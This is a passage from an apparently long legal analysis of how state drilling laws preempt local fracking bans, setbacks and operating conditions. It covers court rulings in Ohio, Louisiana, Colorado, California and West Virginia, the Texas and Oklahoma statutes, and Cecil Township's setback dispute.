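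The Supreme Court of Ohio ruled 4–3 against the city in February 2015. The state constitution lets a city enforce local regulations that do not conflict with general state laws. Justice Judith French, who wrote the lead opinion, found two conflicts. The ordinances prohibited what the state had licensed, because Beck Energy could not use its state permit until the city also approved the well. They also intruded on the state's authority, since the statute reserved to the state "all aspects" of the location, drilling and operation of wells. The city argued that its ordinances dealt with zoning while the statute dealt with safety and geology, a distinction French called "fanciful".

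But French's opinion had only three votes. Justice Terrence O'Donnell agreed that the five ordinances were invalid but did not join her reasoning. Justice Sharon Kennedy joined both opinions, according to the court's own summary, Court News Ohio's *City's Drilling Ordinances Clash with State Oil and Gas Law*. The three dissenters thought local zoning could operate alongside the state's rules. So five of the seven justices signed opinions that either left the question of ordinary zoning open or supported such zoning. French also limited her holding to the five ordinances.

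O'Donnell's argument depended on the technical meanings of "location" and "spacing" in oil and gas law. There, he pointed out, the words refer to a well's position relative to property lines and other wells, which regulators control so that companies do not drain their neighbors' gas or drill more wells than a reservoir needs. In ordinary English, "location" would seem to cover any rule about where a well may go, which would give Ohio cities much less room to regulate than New York towns. Controlling location in the technical sense requires geological knowledge, but O'Donnell thought local officials were better placed to decide whether a well belongs on a residential street, which does not require it. He also noted that Ohio's legislature had named zoning when it wanted to override it, as it did for casinos and hazardous waste.

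There are good reasons to doubt this reading. The state's rules set minimum distances between wells and private dwellings, which protect neighbors rather than the reservoir. Beck Energy's permit also had 29 conditions specific to urbanized areas, on matters such as noise and parking. The state was therefore already regulating some of what zoning regulates. But it did not consider whether an industrial use suited a particular district, and the statute does not mention zoning.

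Justice Judith Lanzinger argued in dissent that the Ohio legislature cannot remove a city's constitutional powers just by declaring that it wants to, and that the local rule has to conflict with something the state actually regulates. A year earlier, the court had struck down part of a statute on towing companies because that part barred cities from regulating the companies but set no rules of its own. French replied that the towing case had not reached the question of conflict, and she described the drilling law as a comprehensive set of regulations. On either view, an Ohio statute that only forbids local rules is at risk, and one that regulates the industry in detail has a better chance of being upheld.

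Ohio and New York are closer than the two rulings suggest. Munroe Falls lost because it ran its own licensing system for drillers, and New York's court would probably have struck down at least the four drilling ordinances as rules about how companies operate. Ohio's legislature has since reused the language of its drilling law. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1509.72* (2026), in force since September 23, 2026, gives the same division "sole and exclusive authority" over carbon sequestration, the underground storage of carbon dioxide. A city that wants to keep storage sites out of its neighborhoods may have to raise O'Donnell's question again.

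### Louisiana's ban on interference

Louisiana's clause leaves towns much less room to argue than New York's. Once the state has issued a drilling permit, no other agency or local government may prohibit the permit holder's well or "in any way interfere" with it. New York's clause displaces a category of local law, so a town can argue that its ordinance belongs in another category. That argument would not help a town in Louisiana, because the clause there prohibits an effect, whatever the type of ordinance. In Congress, the drafters of bills to displace state AI laws must also choose between displacing a category of law and prohibiting an effect.

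St. Tammany Parish had a sympathetic case in some respects. In 2010 it had zoned the land for single-family homes and a few other uses, such as schools and churches, without singling out drilling. In December 2014 the state gave Helis Oil a permit for a well there that would pass through the aquifer supplying the area's drinking water. But the site had been a pine farm for at least thirty years, and there were no buildings within a mile.

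In *St. Tammany Parish Government v. Welsh* (2016), the Louisiana Court of Appeal held that the parish could not use its zoning to block the well. The court found the words "expressly forbidden" in state law sufficient for express preemption. It also found field preemption, because state law covered every phase of drilling and the industry needed uniform rules. The zoning remained in force for other purposes.

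The parish argued that its authority came from the state constitution, which gives local governments the power to zone. But the same article of the constitution provides that nothing in it may abridge the state's police power (its general power to protect the public), and the court counted drilling permits as an exercise of that power. A local group also made an argument like the one that had succeeded in Pennsylvania, based on the Louisiana constitution's protection of the environment. The court replied that the provision directs the legislature to pass laws to protect the environment, and the legislature had done so.

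Louisiana law did give the parish a limited say. State agencies must "consider" a parish's master plan before taking actions that affect it. The parish argued that this required agencies to heed the plan. The court held that the state official who issued the permit only had to examine the plan and think about it, which he had done.

When the Supreme Court of Louisiana refused to hear the parish's appeal, two of the dissenting justices explained why they would have heard it. Justice Jeannette Knoll made essentially the argument that had won in New York, that the drilling law did not displace zoning because zoning was a separate subject from oil and gas regulation. She also criticized the lower court for treating only the drilling permit as an exercise of the state's police power, when the court's own precedents put zoning in the same category. Her objection has some force on the constitutional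 question, but it is harder to reconcile with the statute, because a zoning rule that keeps out a permitted well interferes with drilling even if zoning is a separate subject.

The Louisiana Legislature has kept the law's prohibition on interference. The subsection has no exception for local roads, so even a traffic rule could be challenged if it prevented a company from reaching its site.

The table tests three local rules against each clause. The courts decided only the three results marked "decided". The others are inferences from the wording and the judges' reasoning.

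| | New York | Ohio | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the clause displaces** | Local laws "relating to the regulation of" the industry | Local control of the "permitting, location, and spacing" of wells | Any local act that prohibits or interferes with a state-permitted well |
| **What it saves** | Local roads and property taxes | Streets and heavy-vehicle permits, unless they unfairly impede drilling | Nothing in the same subsection |
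| **Zoning that excludes wells** | Stands, even across a whole town (decided, 2014) | Uncertain; the 2015 ruling left it open | Fails against a state-permitted well (decided, 2016) |
| **Local drilling permit** | Probably fails if it sets operating conditions | Fails (decided, 2015) | Almost certainly fails if it can delay or stop a state-permitted well |
| **Truck route** | Stands under the exception for roads | Probably stands if it treats drillers like other heavy haulers | Probably stands unless it interferes with access to the well |

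## Testing for conflict when the higher law is silent

The drilling laws of New York, Ohio and Louisiana each have a clause on local power that judges can interpret. Colorado's Oil and Gas Conservation Act did not forbid cities or counties to regulate drilling. When cities banned drilling, the courts had to decide whether the bans were in operational conflict (Colorado's term for conflict preemption) with the act. Where state law is silent on local power, a local government can usually regulate some of what drillers do, but courts in Colorado, California and West Virginia have struck down nearly every outright ban they have reviewed.

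### Greeley and La Plata County, 1992

In August 1985 the city of Greeley, north of Denver, gave Lundvall Brothers a permit to drill four gas wells in a residential district. The company also had a state permit. Six weeks later the city council banned all oil and gas drilling in the city, which cancelled the city permit, and in November voters approved a separate ban. Drillers who violated the voters' ban faced up to ninety days in jail, and each day of violation was a separate offense.

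The trial judge and the state's Court of Appeals both ruled that the act left cities no say over drilling. In *Voss v. Lundvall Bros., Inc.* (1992), the Colorado Supreme Court also ruled against Greeley, but for a narrower reason. It held that a home rule city keeps its zoning power over drilling but may not use it to ban drilling entirely, because a total ban defeats the state's interest in efficient production and in a fair share for everyone who owns part of a common pool.

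The court decided *Bowen/Edwards* on the same day. That case concerned La Plata County's regulations requiring drillers to apply to the county before drilling. The court refused to strike the regulations down as a whole, but warned that a county could not impose technical conditions on drilling where the state had none, or safety rules contrary to the state's. It had too little information to say whether La Plata's rules did either, so it sent the case back for a decision "under a fully developed evidentiary record".

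Greeley paid oil and gas companies $388,000 in settlements, according to KUNC's *Historic Greeley Ruling Looms Large Over Colorado Fracking Challenges* (2014). Former city attorney Richard Brady still considered the case a partial victory because the state had not won exclusive control. Consistent with his view, the City of Greeley says the state generally controls what happens underground and during active drilling, including fracking, while the city regulates many of the surrounding activities.

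Over the next two decades, lower courts reviewed local rules one by one. Boulder County District Court's *Colorado Oil and Gas Association v. City of Lafayette* (2014) summarizes the main cases. In 2002 the Court of Appeals reviewed an ordinance from the town of Frederick that required a special permit for each well. It struck down the provisions that conflicted with specific state rules but upheld others, such as those on access roads, above-ground structures and the cost of emergency services. The court reasoned that the town's process might delay a well, but the town could not use it to prevent one. In 2006 the same court struck down Gunnison County's rules on fines, financial guarantees and access to company records, and ordered an evidentiary hearing on the rest.

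### Local, state or mixed concern

Colorado's constitution protects a home rule city's local affairs, so Longmont's ban would have survived any conflict with the state's drilling law if the court had classified fracking as a local concern.

In *Longmont*, the Colorado Supreme Court admitted that *Voss* had caused confusion by merging the question of whose concern a matter is with the question of whether the state and local laws conflict. It answered the two questions separately, using four factors to decide the first.

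| Factor | What the court found | Whom it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Need for uniform rules statewide | Pools cross city limits, so a ban could waste oil and gas and shift production from some owners to others | The state |
| Effects outside the city | Higher production costs, lower royalties, and possibly more bans elsewhere | The state |
| Who has traditionally regulated the matter | The state has overseen oil and gas since 1915, and cities have long controlled land use | Neither |
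| What the state constitution assigns | It gives neither fracking to the state nor all land use control to localities | Neither |

The court concluded that fracking was a matter of mixed state and local concern. On such matters, state law overrides a conflicting home-rule city law just as it would a county's, so home rule could not protect Longmont's ban if it conflicted with state law.

The court valued uniform rules only as a way to serve a particular state goal, in this case production. Citizen groups defending the ban argued that new technology had reduced the need for uniform rules since 1992. The judge in the Lafayette case had partly agreed, noting that horizontal drilling made the location and spacing of wells less important. The Supreme Court replied that operators fracked virtually all of Colorado's wells, so a ban on fracking could still hold back production even if other methods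 existed.

On uniformity, Lafayette had argued instead that any conflict with state policy was hypothetical, because nobody had drilled a new well there since 1994. The Boulder County District Court answered that no Colorado court had ever used a sliding scale based on how often a local rule would apply. The city also pointed out that companies could reach the gas by drilling sideways from outside its limits. The judge counted this against the city, because the wells would then be in another community.

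The court's most speculative finding was that Longmont's ban might encourage other municipalities to pass their own, which could end in "a de facto statewide ban". The concern had some basis. Haynes Boone's *Colorado Supreme Court Affirms Preemption of Fracking Bans*, a law firm commentary, lists Broomfield, Lafayette, Boulder and Boulder County among the other places with bans or pauses at the time. But the court cited no evidence about how many more would follow, and took the idea from an earlier case about a town that had banned bicycles from its streets. The argument also oddly makes a local law weaker when other towns are likely to agree with it. The state's best answer is that bans in many towns can stop production that a ban in one town would barely affect, and that no single town has a reason to consider their combined effect.

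### What "materially impede or destroy" means

The court then had to decide whether the ban conflicted with state law. Colorado courts had used two tests. Under one, an ordinance failed if it forbade what a state statute authorized, or authorized what a statute forbade. Under the other, it failed if it would "materially impede or destroy" a state interest.

The choice mattered because Longmont argued that no state law affirmatively authorized fracking. The city could point to *Ryals v. City of Englewood*, which the same court had decided in January 2016, four months before the *Longmont* ruling. Englewood, a Denver suburb, barred certain sex offenders from living near schools, parks and similar places, and a federal judge had found that the ordinance closed 99 percent of the city to them. State law required a supervising officer to approve an offender's new home, but the majority held that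 state approval did not stop a city from adding its own restrictions.

Justice Hood, joined by Justice Gabriel, wrote in dissent that "approval by the state, plus disapproval by a locality, equals conflict". Gabriel then wrote the unanimous opinion in *Longmont*, which followed the dissent's approach. The material impediment test became the general standard. An ordinance that forbids what the state authorizes always fails this test, but an ordinance can also fail when the state has not specifically authorized the activity.

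To identify the state's interest, the court looked to the act's stated purpose of letting each pool produce "up to its maximum efficient rate of production" and to the rules of the Colorado Oil and Gas Conservation Commission. Those rules required operators to disclose the chemicals they used and give notice before fracking, and kept some waste pits out of floodplains. Under Longmont's ban, an operator who followed every rule still could not frack, so the rules had no purpose in the city. The court concluded that the ban materially impeded state law.

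The industry association also argued that only the commission could regulate the technical side of drilling, so any local technical rule would automatically conflict with state law. The court rejected this argument because it found nothing in the act that gave the commission exclusive power. It read the warning in *Bowen/Edwards* about technical conditions to mean only that the commission had already written many technical rules, which a local rule might contradict. The court also refused to find that the state had occupied the whole field.

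Cities had asked for this limit. Wilson (2015), in *Brief of the Colorado Municipal League in Support of Defendant-Appellant*, urged the courts to decide the case on operational conflict and avoid implied preemption. A city that loses on conflict loses one ordinance, but if the state occupies the field, every city loses all its rules on the subject, including those nobody has challenged.

### Why the evidence did not count

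Longmont wanted a trial. It offered evidence that other methods were at least as efficient as fracking and that fracking endangered public health, and it relied on the instruction in *Bowen/Edwards* to develop a full record. The court ruled that in "virtually all cases" judges should compare the state and local rules as written, without asking how they work "on the ground". It therefore did not matter whether the ban had stopped any production in Longmont or whether a company could frack safely there. The law firm commentary *Colorado Supreme Court Re-Affirms State Preemption of Local Government Fracking Bans* (Davis Graham & Stubbs) took this to mean that judges should usually decide such cases on summary judgment, without a trial.

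Kramer (2019), in *Colorado Preemption Law*, criticized the change. He was not neutral, having defended the ban as Longmont's assistant city attorney, but he makes two good points. The court barely explained why it had abandoned its 1992 approach, and its reasoning could defeat almost any ban on an activity that the state regulates in detail. Under that reasoning, extensive state rules show an interest in uniformity, and a local ban impedes that interest by disturbing uniformity. In Kramer's view, this gets around field preemption's requirement of proof that the legislature meant to leave localities no room to regulate.

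The act's statement of purpose also helps his side somewhat. It calls for maximum efficient production "consistent with the protection of public health, safety, and welfare". A city could argue that banning an unsafe method serves that purpose, and whether the method is unsafe is a question of fact. The court itself relied on some facts to show that the state needed uniform rules, citing a record in which many operators had decided that fracking was necessary. It accepted the operators' judgment about production but gave no weight to the city's evidence about health.

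Still, there are good reasons to compare the texts. If the result depended on evidence, Longmont might win and Lafayette might lose because their judges disagreed about how convincing an expert was. A new study could reopen either case. The legislature had also told the commission to weigh production against health, and a judge at trial would have to weigh them again. I find these reasons persuasive for a total ban, since anyone can see from the ordinance that it forbids what the state rules regulate, but weaker for a partial restriction. A rule that seems modest might leave no usable drilling site in one town and hundreds in the next, and a judge who reads only the text cannot tell which effect it has.

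### Fort Collins's five-year pause

Fort Collins argued that a temporary measure deserved different treatment. In November 2013 its voters had approved a five-year pause on fracking so that the city could study the effects on health and property values. The Colorado Supreme Court struck down the pause in *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016), finding that it made the state's rules pointless until 2018.

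The city called the pause a "time-out" that kept things as they were while it did research. The court disagreed, because operators across Colorado already used fracking and the pause stopped them from using it in the city. The court contrasted the case with a ten-month halt on development in Central City's casino district, and called a five-year pause "different in kind" from a brief one. It took no position on a pause of "materially shorter duration". But it relied on a federal ruling from New Jersey that had struck down a one-year pause on turning rental apartments into condominiums, so a city cannot assume that a year is short enough.

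### Monterey County: who decides which methods to use

The oil under Monterey County, California, is so thick that companies drill extra wells to inject steam, which heats the oil and makes it flow. In 2016, 56 percent of the county's voters approved Measure Z, which banned fracking, the underground disposal of oil wastewater and its storage in ponds, and the drilling of new wells on all land outside city limits. Chevron, other producers and royalty owners filed six lawsuits. The county agreed not to enforce the measure during the litigation and later dropped its appeal, leaving the measure's sponsor, Protect Monterey County, to defend it.

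California's statute was more specific than Colorado's. Since 1961 it has directed the state's oil and gas supervisor to oversee wells "so as to permit" operators to use "all methods and practices" that the supervisor considers suitable for recovering more oil. In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. County of Monterey* (2023), Justice Jenkins wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court that the statute conflicted with Measure Z over who chooses the methods. The statute left that choice to the supervisor, case by case, while the measure made it in advance for the whole county.

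The court treated the ban on new wells as a ban on methods, although it looked more like a rule about where drilling could happen, which California usually leaves to local zoning. The court relied on the measure's definition of a well, which covered any well that aided the recovery of oil, including steam and wastewater wells in fields already in production.

Protect Monterey County argued that an operator could obey both laws by not using the banned methods, or by leaving the county. Jenkins replied that compliance with both must be "reasonably possible". Without that requirement, a local law would almost never conflict with a state law, because people can nearly always comply by giving up the activity. In 1920 the court had held that state law displaced a local speed limit lower than the state's, even though drivers could obey both limits by driving more slowly or not driving.

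The sponsor also quoted an earlier ruling that an ordinance contradicts state law only if it prohibits what the state "demands". The court read that line broadly, to cover what a statute permits or authorizes, so California's position is close to the *Ryals* dissenters'. But its ruling is narrower than Colorado's, because it depends on a statute about production methods and leaves open whether a county may ban oil production through "proper zoning restrictions".

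The courts never decided whether the fracking clause was valid. A plaintiff needs a real stake in the outcome, and a dispute must have developed far enough for a court to resolve it. None of the companies that sued used fracking in Monterey County or planned to, so the trial judge dismissed that part of the case. The companies did not appeal the dismissal, so the Supreme Court had no reason to rule on the clause. Some plaintiffs had complained that the measure's backers promoted it to voters as a fracking ban even though the county had no fracking.

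Monterey's fracking ban might have fared better than the other two clauses. In a footnote, the court wrote that separate California statutes on fracking and similar treatments may show that the legislature wanted the state and localities to share authority over those treatments. It found no similar language about production methods in general. The court did not decide in its 2023 ruling whether the fracking ban was valid, and in 2024 the legislature gave localities more power to limit drilling.

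### Two West Virginia courts read silence against the locality

In Colorado, the lack of a clause about local power helped cities keep some authority, but a West Virginia trial judge drew the opposite conclusion. In March 2011 the state's Department of Environmental Protection permitted two gas wells in an industrial park across the river from Morgantown, outside the city limits. That June the city banned horizontal drilling with fracking within the city and for a mile beyond it.

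In *Northeast Natural Energy, LLC v. City of Morgantown* (2011), the Circuit Court of Monongalia County struck down the ban less than two months later. Judge Susan Tucker noted that the state's drilling law set out a complete permit system with "no exception" for municipalities, and concluded that the state had exclusive control. The city had claimed a home rule power to regulate fracking as a nuisance, but West Virginia courts resolve any reasonable doubt about a city's power against the city. The judge wrote that the narrow legal issue did not allow her to consider environmental concerns, though she pointed out that the governor had just ordered the department to take steps to protect safety and the environment.

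In May, before the ban, Morgantown's utility board raised questions about how the wells might affect the Monongahela River. In negotiations, the driller agreed to the safeguards the board asked for, and the state added them to the permits.

In January 2016, Fayette County, in the south of the state, banned the disposal of oil and gas wastewater anywhere in the county, after its commissioners became concerned that two disposal wells were leaking wastewater into streams. EQT, a gas producer, sued the next day. Another company ran those two wells. EQT had held a state permit for its own disposal well in the county since 1986, and nobody had accused that well of leaking. A federal trial judge ruled for EQT that June, and an appeals court agreed by two votes to one in August 2017.

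The county's case seemed better than Morgantown's. A state statute let counties act against "anything which the commission determines to be a public nuisance", and the state's water pollution law had a savings clause that preserved local rights to suppress nuisances. Judge Harris, writing for the majority in *EQT Production Company v. Wender* (2017), held that neither provision let a county cancel a state permit. She relied on a 1943 case in which West Virginia's highest court had stopped a city from banning the sale of low-alcohol beer by a state-licensed shop. She read the savings clause as letting the county sue over a particular well that was harming people, but not declare every disposal well a nuisance, including those that worked properly.

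Judge James Wynn dissented because he thought West Virginia's own high court should answer the question. In 1985 that court had upheld a city's ban on the permanent disposal of hazardous waste, but interpreted it to cover only improper disposal. Wynn reasonably found the precedent unsettled, but it also shows how a county could have written an ordinance that avoided the problem. An ordinance against leaking or badly run wells would have covered the wells that worried the commissioners and given EQT much less to object to.

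### An invented rule: no pumping at night

Suppose that in 2016, before Colorado rewrote its drilling law, a home rule city there had passed this ordinance: "No person may operate hydraulic fracturing pumps between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. within 1,000 feet of a home."

A court would first apply the four factors. The state has an interest in uniform rules for fracking, but the ordinance leaves the pool open to production and does not change the pattern of wells. Its effects outside the city are smaller than those of a ban. Royalty owners elsewhere might wait longer for their money, and if every city copied the rule, nights would be quiet across Colorado and fracking would continue during the day. Tradition supports both sides, since cities regulate noise and the state regulates drilling, and the constitution assigns the matter to neither. The court would almost certainly call it a mixed concern,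 so the ordinance would stand only if it did not conflict with state law.

The answer depends on what the commission's rules contain. If they cover chemicals, notice and waste but not noise or working hours, an operator can follow both the rules and the ordinance, so the ordinance does not make any of the rules pointless. The industry would argue that such detailed rules show a need for uniformity in all fracking regulation. The city could reply that *Longmont* refused to give the commission exclusive power over technical matters, and that the Frederick ruling allowed local rules that delay a well without preventing it, and the city would probably win.

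If the commission had a rule that allowed pumping at night near homes as long as the noise stayed below a set level, the ordinance would fail because it forbids what the rule authorizes. A judge who followed *Longmont* would not need to know that the ordinance extends a 240-hour pumping job from ten days of continuous work to sixteen, and would not hear from neighbors who could not sleep. The city would do better to regulate something the commission had left alone, perhaps the hours when trucks may use residential streets to reach the site.

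## Choosing between a ban, a pause, a setback and operating conditions

A town that has checked its powers against state law still has to decide what its ordinance will forbid. It can ban drilling, halt it for a time, keep wells a set distance from homes, judge each site separately, or let companies drill under conditions on noise, trucks and hours. The choice affects how the ordinance fares in court, how the legislature reacts, and how much the town might owe mineral owners. Denton, Texas, tried a setback and then a ban within two years, and neither worked.

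### Denton's setback and Denton's ban

Denton sits on the Barnett Shale, north of Dallas and Fort Worth. In January 2013 the city adopted a 1,200-foot setback between new wells and homes. Later that year a Dallas company began drilling within 600 feet of houses. The city sued to stop it but dropped the suit five days later, because the company's state permits were older than the ordinance. Under Texas law, the rules in force when a developer first applies for a permit generally govern the project. The city then signed an agreement that let the drilling continue.

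*Bringing a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2016), a student comment in the *Houston Law Review*, traces the ban to this failure. Residents who had lost faith in the setback petitioned for a ban on fracking. The city council rejected the petition 5–2 in July 2014, and the question went to the voters. Opponents of the ban spent more than $700,000, about ten times as much as its supporters, but 59 percent of voters approved it in November.

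The Texas General Land Office, which manages the state's own minerals, sued the next morning. The Texas Oil and Gas Association filed a separate suit. Both plaintiffs argued that the state's regulation of drilling implicitly displaced the ban, without claiming that any statute did so expressly. Denton replied that fracking was a public nuisance.

The city had a respectable case. Texas courts presume that a home rule city's ordinance is valid and require the legislature to show with "unmistakable clarity" that it meant to displace one. The state's natural resources code also recognized the power of home rule cities to regulate mineral development. But the power to regulate an activity does not always include the power to ban it, as Greeley had learned in Colorado. The comment treats the legislature's haste as a sign that it doubted the state would win. The legislature may also have wanted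 to avoid a long wait, since Longmont's ban was by then in its third year.

Texas legislators introduced eleven bills in response to Denton's fracking ban. House Bill 40 (HB 40) was introduced in March 2015, passed the House 125–20 and the Senate 24–7, and took effect when Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 18. Abbott said it would spare Texas "a patchwork quilt of regulations".

Denton's council still put off a repeal in early June, after more than four hours of testimony. The law firm Baker Donelson described the risk that, if the lawsuits went ahead, a court would first interpret HB 40 in a case about an outright ban and issue a ruling that hurt other cities. Two groups that had joined the suits on Denton's side also urged repeal. The council repealed the ban on June 16, and the courts dismissed both suits in September without ruling on the ban.

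Denton's choice of a ban hurt other cities. A narrower Senate bill would only have stopped cities from banning fracking, but it never got a hearing. HB 40 covered every local rule on oil and gas, including setbacks and noise limits that had caused no statewide dispute. The industry had also complained about long setbacks, so it might have sought a broad law anyway, but the ban gave it an opportunity to do so.

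### The four tests in HB 40

The Texas Legislature gave the state exclusive jurisdiction over any "oil and gas operation", a term that covers every activity associated with finding, producing, processing or moving oil and gas. It then made an exception for cities. A city's ordinance stands only if it passes all four of these tests:

1. It regulates only aboveground activity. The statute's examples are fire and emergency response, traffic, lights, noise, notice and reasonable setbacks.
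2. It is commercially reasonable.
3. It does not effectively prohibit an operation by a reasonably prudent operator.
4. No other state or federal law preempts it.

The first test depends on the kind of rule, regardless of its cost. A city rule requiring underground shutoff valves, which stop the flow if a hurricane wrecks the wellhead, fails the test even if the valves are cheap. Fort Worth officials feared that their ban on wastewater injection wells would fail for the same reason.

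The second test is harder to predict. An ordinance is commercially reasonable if a reasonably prudent operator could still "fully, effectively, and economically" develop the oil and gas. The standard is objective, so a company cannot win by showing that it is short of money. A cost that a prudent operator could afford when gas is expensive may be too much when gas is cheap, so the same ordinance could pass in one year and fail in another. The word "fully" poses the greatest risk to cities, because almost any setback leaves some gas out of reach. A court would probably not read it so literally, since that would make the statute's permission for reasonable setbacks nearly meaningless. The chairman of the House committee that wrote the bill said lawmakers had deliberately left the definition flexible.

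A court presumes that an ordinance is commercially reasonable if it has been in effect for at least five years and the drilling at issue has continued under it. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence, for example on current prices. The presumption does not apply to the other three tests, so a twenty-year-old rule on underground valves still fails. Denton's 1,200-foot setback was a little over two years old when HB 40 passed and could not have qualified before 2018. The statute does not specify whether an amendment restarts the five years, so a city has a reason to leave an old ordinance unchanged even when it could be improved.

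The exception covers only municipalities, so Texas counties have no equivalent.

Cities and environmental groups disagreed about how much local regulation had survived. The Texas Municipal League fought the original bill but accepted a version that protected rules on setbacks, trucks and noise. It estimated that more than 80 percent of what most cities regulated was safe. The Environmental Defense Fund said the bill threatened the ordinances of more than 300 cities. The League had negotiated the compromise, so it had reason to present it as a success, but the first test does not bar local rules on most of what neighbors complain about.

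### Oklahoma's list

Until 2015, Oklahoma law expressly preserved cities' power to prevent drilling within their limits. Senate Bill 809, signed eleven days after HB 40, repealed that provision and replaced it with a list of what local governments may regulate. They may regulate road use, traffic, noise and odors, as long as they do not contradict state rules. They may set reasonable setbacks and fencing requirements, but these may not "effectively prohibit or ban" any oil and gas operation. They may also control building in floodplains as far as federal flood insurance requires. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, controls everything else.

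In *Texas Uses Preemption Power to Shut Down Local Fracking Bans*, a Washington Legal Foundation commentary, Thornton (2015) favored both the Texas and Oklahoma laws and thought Oklahoma's was more flexible. Oklahoma's law covers counties as well as cities and has no aboveground test, but courts have applied its list of permitted local rules rigidly.

Norman, Oklahoma, required drillers to carry a $2 million umbrella insurance policy. Magnum Energy, which had operated a well there since 1989, asked for an exemption, and the city refused in 2018. A 1931 ruling had upheld a similar insurance rule in Oklahoma City as an ordinary use of the police power. In *Magnum Energy v. Bd. of Adjustment for the City of Norman* (2022), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma unanimously held that the 2015 law had ended that power over oil and gas. Insurance was not on the law's list of matters cities could still regulate,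 so Norman's rule was void regardless of what the policy cost.

Kingfisher County lost in much the same way in 2018. Its commissioners had stopped issuing permits for temporary wastewater pipes along county roads because they worried about leaks. KGOU (2018) reported that oil companies replied that the ban would put more trucks on the roads and push them to frack with fresh water instead of recycled water. The county could not defend its ban as a rule on "road use" because the court took those words to mean vehicles on the road, not pipes beside it.

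Oklahoma also has no presumption in favor of older rules. Oklahoma's *Attorney General Opinion 2015-12* (2015) concluded that a setback that effectively prohibits drilling is void even if it predates the statute or lets a driller appeal to a local board.

Cities therefore have to draft their rules differently under the two laws. An Oklahoma city has to keep its rule within the subjects the statute lists, while a Texas city has to limit its rule to surface activity and be ready to prove that a competent company could still operate under it.

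### How Texas cities have used what was left

Cities did little at first in response to HB 40. In late 2016 the *Houston Law Review* comment found no pending lawsuit challenging a city ordinance under the law, and no widespread rewriting of local rules. Low drilling activity may partly explain this. The Municipal League declined to publish a model ordinance because what is commercially reasonable would vary by city.

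Some drafting did follow the statute closely. UT Law's *Between a Gas Rock and a Hard Place* (2017), a set of conference slides on land use law, presented HB 40's examples as the list of what cities could regulate. The stated purpose of a city drilling ordinance in eCode360's *The exploration, development, and production of oil and gas* (2017) is to regulate "present and future aboveground activity". A purpose clause like that is easy to add and may help with the first test, but a judge will still look at what each rule does.

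No Texas appeals court appears to have used the four tests to decide whether an ordinance stands. The closest case came from Port Arthur, where Kirk Thomas had a state permit for landfarming, which means disposing of drilling mud by spreading it on soil. After neighbors complained about heavy trucks, the city enforced its weight limit on their street, which required Thomas to get a permit for overweight loads and post a bond for repairs. He argued that HB 40 displaced the limit as the city applied it to him.

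The court of appeals thought a trial had to establish whether the city's enforcement was commercially reasonable, according to a summary by the Texas business group TCJL. Thomas had evidence that lighter loads would make his business unprofitable and put more trucks on the street, and the city had evidence of damage to the road. The property had two other ways in, one of which might still have been usable, although it was steep and crossed a railroad track.

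Under HB 40, whether a city's rule survives depends on local conditions. A Texas city can therefore get a hearing on the evidence, which Longmont was refused, but it may need a trial to defend a truck limit. A city that expects a trial should record road damage, alternative routes and complaints before it starts enforcing the limit.

### When a setback becomes a ban

Texas and Oklahoma both allow reasonable setbacks but forbid effective prohibitions, and a long enough setback is effectively a prohibition. Simple geometry gives a rough estimate of the distance at which a setback becomes one.

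Suppose houses stand on a square grid, *s* feet apart. The points farthest from any house are the centers of the squares, which are *s*/√2 feet from the nearest houses. A setback of *r* feet therefore rules out drilling everywhere if *r* is at least *s*/√2, or equivalently if *s*² is at most 2*r*². Each house accounts for *s*² square feet, so no legal drilling site remains once there is at least one house for every 2*r*² square feet.

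| Setback | Evenly spaced houses cover all land at one house per | House-free circle needed for a single legal site |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 11.5 acres | 18 acres |
| 600 feet | 16.5 acres | 26 acres |
| 1,200 feet | 66 acres | 104 acres |
| 2,500 feet | 287 acres | 451 acres |

Doubling a setback quadruples these areas, so a change that looks modest in feet can close a whole town to drilling. Real houses cluster, which leaves gaps. The same number of houses scattered at random would leave about a fifth of the land open, and a compact village surrounded by fields would leave much more. The last column applies however the houses are arranged. A site is legal only if no protected building stands within the setback, so a planner can test an ordinance by looking on a map for circles of that radius with no protected buildings. In practice the circle has to be slightly larger, because a well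 pad takes up several acres.

Cecil Township, southwest of Pittsburgh, was one of the towns that defeated Act 13. It has about 26 square miles of land and roughly 15,000 residents. In November 2024 its supervisors raised the setback for new shale gas wells from 500 feet to 2,500 feet for homes and businesses, and to 5,000 feet for schools and hospitals. With a 2,500-foot setback, 58 houses on an even grid would be enough to rule out new wells throughout the township, compared with about 1,450 houses at 500 feet.

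Range Resources, a gas company with regional headquarters in Cecil, challenged the ordinance in December 2024 under Pennsylvania's rule against exclusionary zoning, according to a legal review by Penn State (2025). Range had useful evidence for its claim. At a hearing in May 2024, a supervisor had said that a 2,500-foot setback would effectively zone out drilling, which the township could not lawfully do, according to Farm and Dairy's *Cecil Township dismisses Range Resources’ challenge to wellpad setback ordinance*. The county planning commission had advised against the ordinance that August, when the proposed setback was still shorter.

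The township gave three answers:

- **Existing pads.** The ordinance exempts Range's five well pads, which have more than 25 wells. They cover about 60 percent of the township, according to Observer-Reporter's *Cecil supervisors approve ordinance revision increasing setbacks for new well pads*.
- **Long laterals.** Range can drill sideways for as much as four miles, so it can reach gas under the township from a distant pad.
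- **A waiver.** A landowner may host a well inside the setback if every owner within 2,500 feet agrees. The township added this after the supervisor's remark.

The township's best answer to an exclusionary zoning claim is its exemption for existing pads, because drilling plainly continues there. The laterals help less, because such a claim concerns what the township allows on its own land. The waiver is of little use in a settled area. With one property for every ten acres, a driller would need about 45 signatures, and a single refusal would block the well. The waiver is probably lawful, though, because in 1917 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Chicago rule that let neighbors consent to billboards the city otherwise prohibited.

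None of this has produced a ruling on the setback itself. In June 2025 the township's zoning hearing board dismissed the challenge 2–0, finding that Range had no standing and that the dispute was not ripe, because the township had never applied the ordinance to the company and Range had no permit pending. Range appealed to the Washington County Court of Common Pleas on July 15, according to PA Environment Daily's *Range Resources Files Appeal Of The Dismissal Of Its Zoning Hearing Board* (2025). Range argued that the board lacked a quorum and that its members were biased, and it asked the court to review the evidence afresh. MarkWest Liberty Midstream, a pipeline company, brought a separate challenge. Range's appeal appears to be undecided as of December 2026. If the court lets Range sue, the arguments about pads, laterals and waivers will become relevant.

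In May 2025, before the court had ruled, a state Senate committee approved a bill, prompted by Cecil's ordinance, to withhold gas impact fees from municipalities that restrict drilling in this way.

### How the forms have fared

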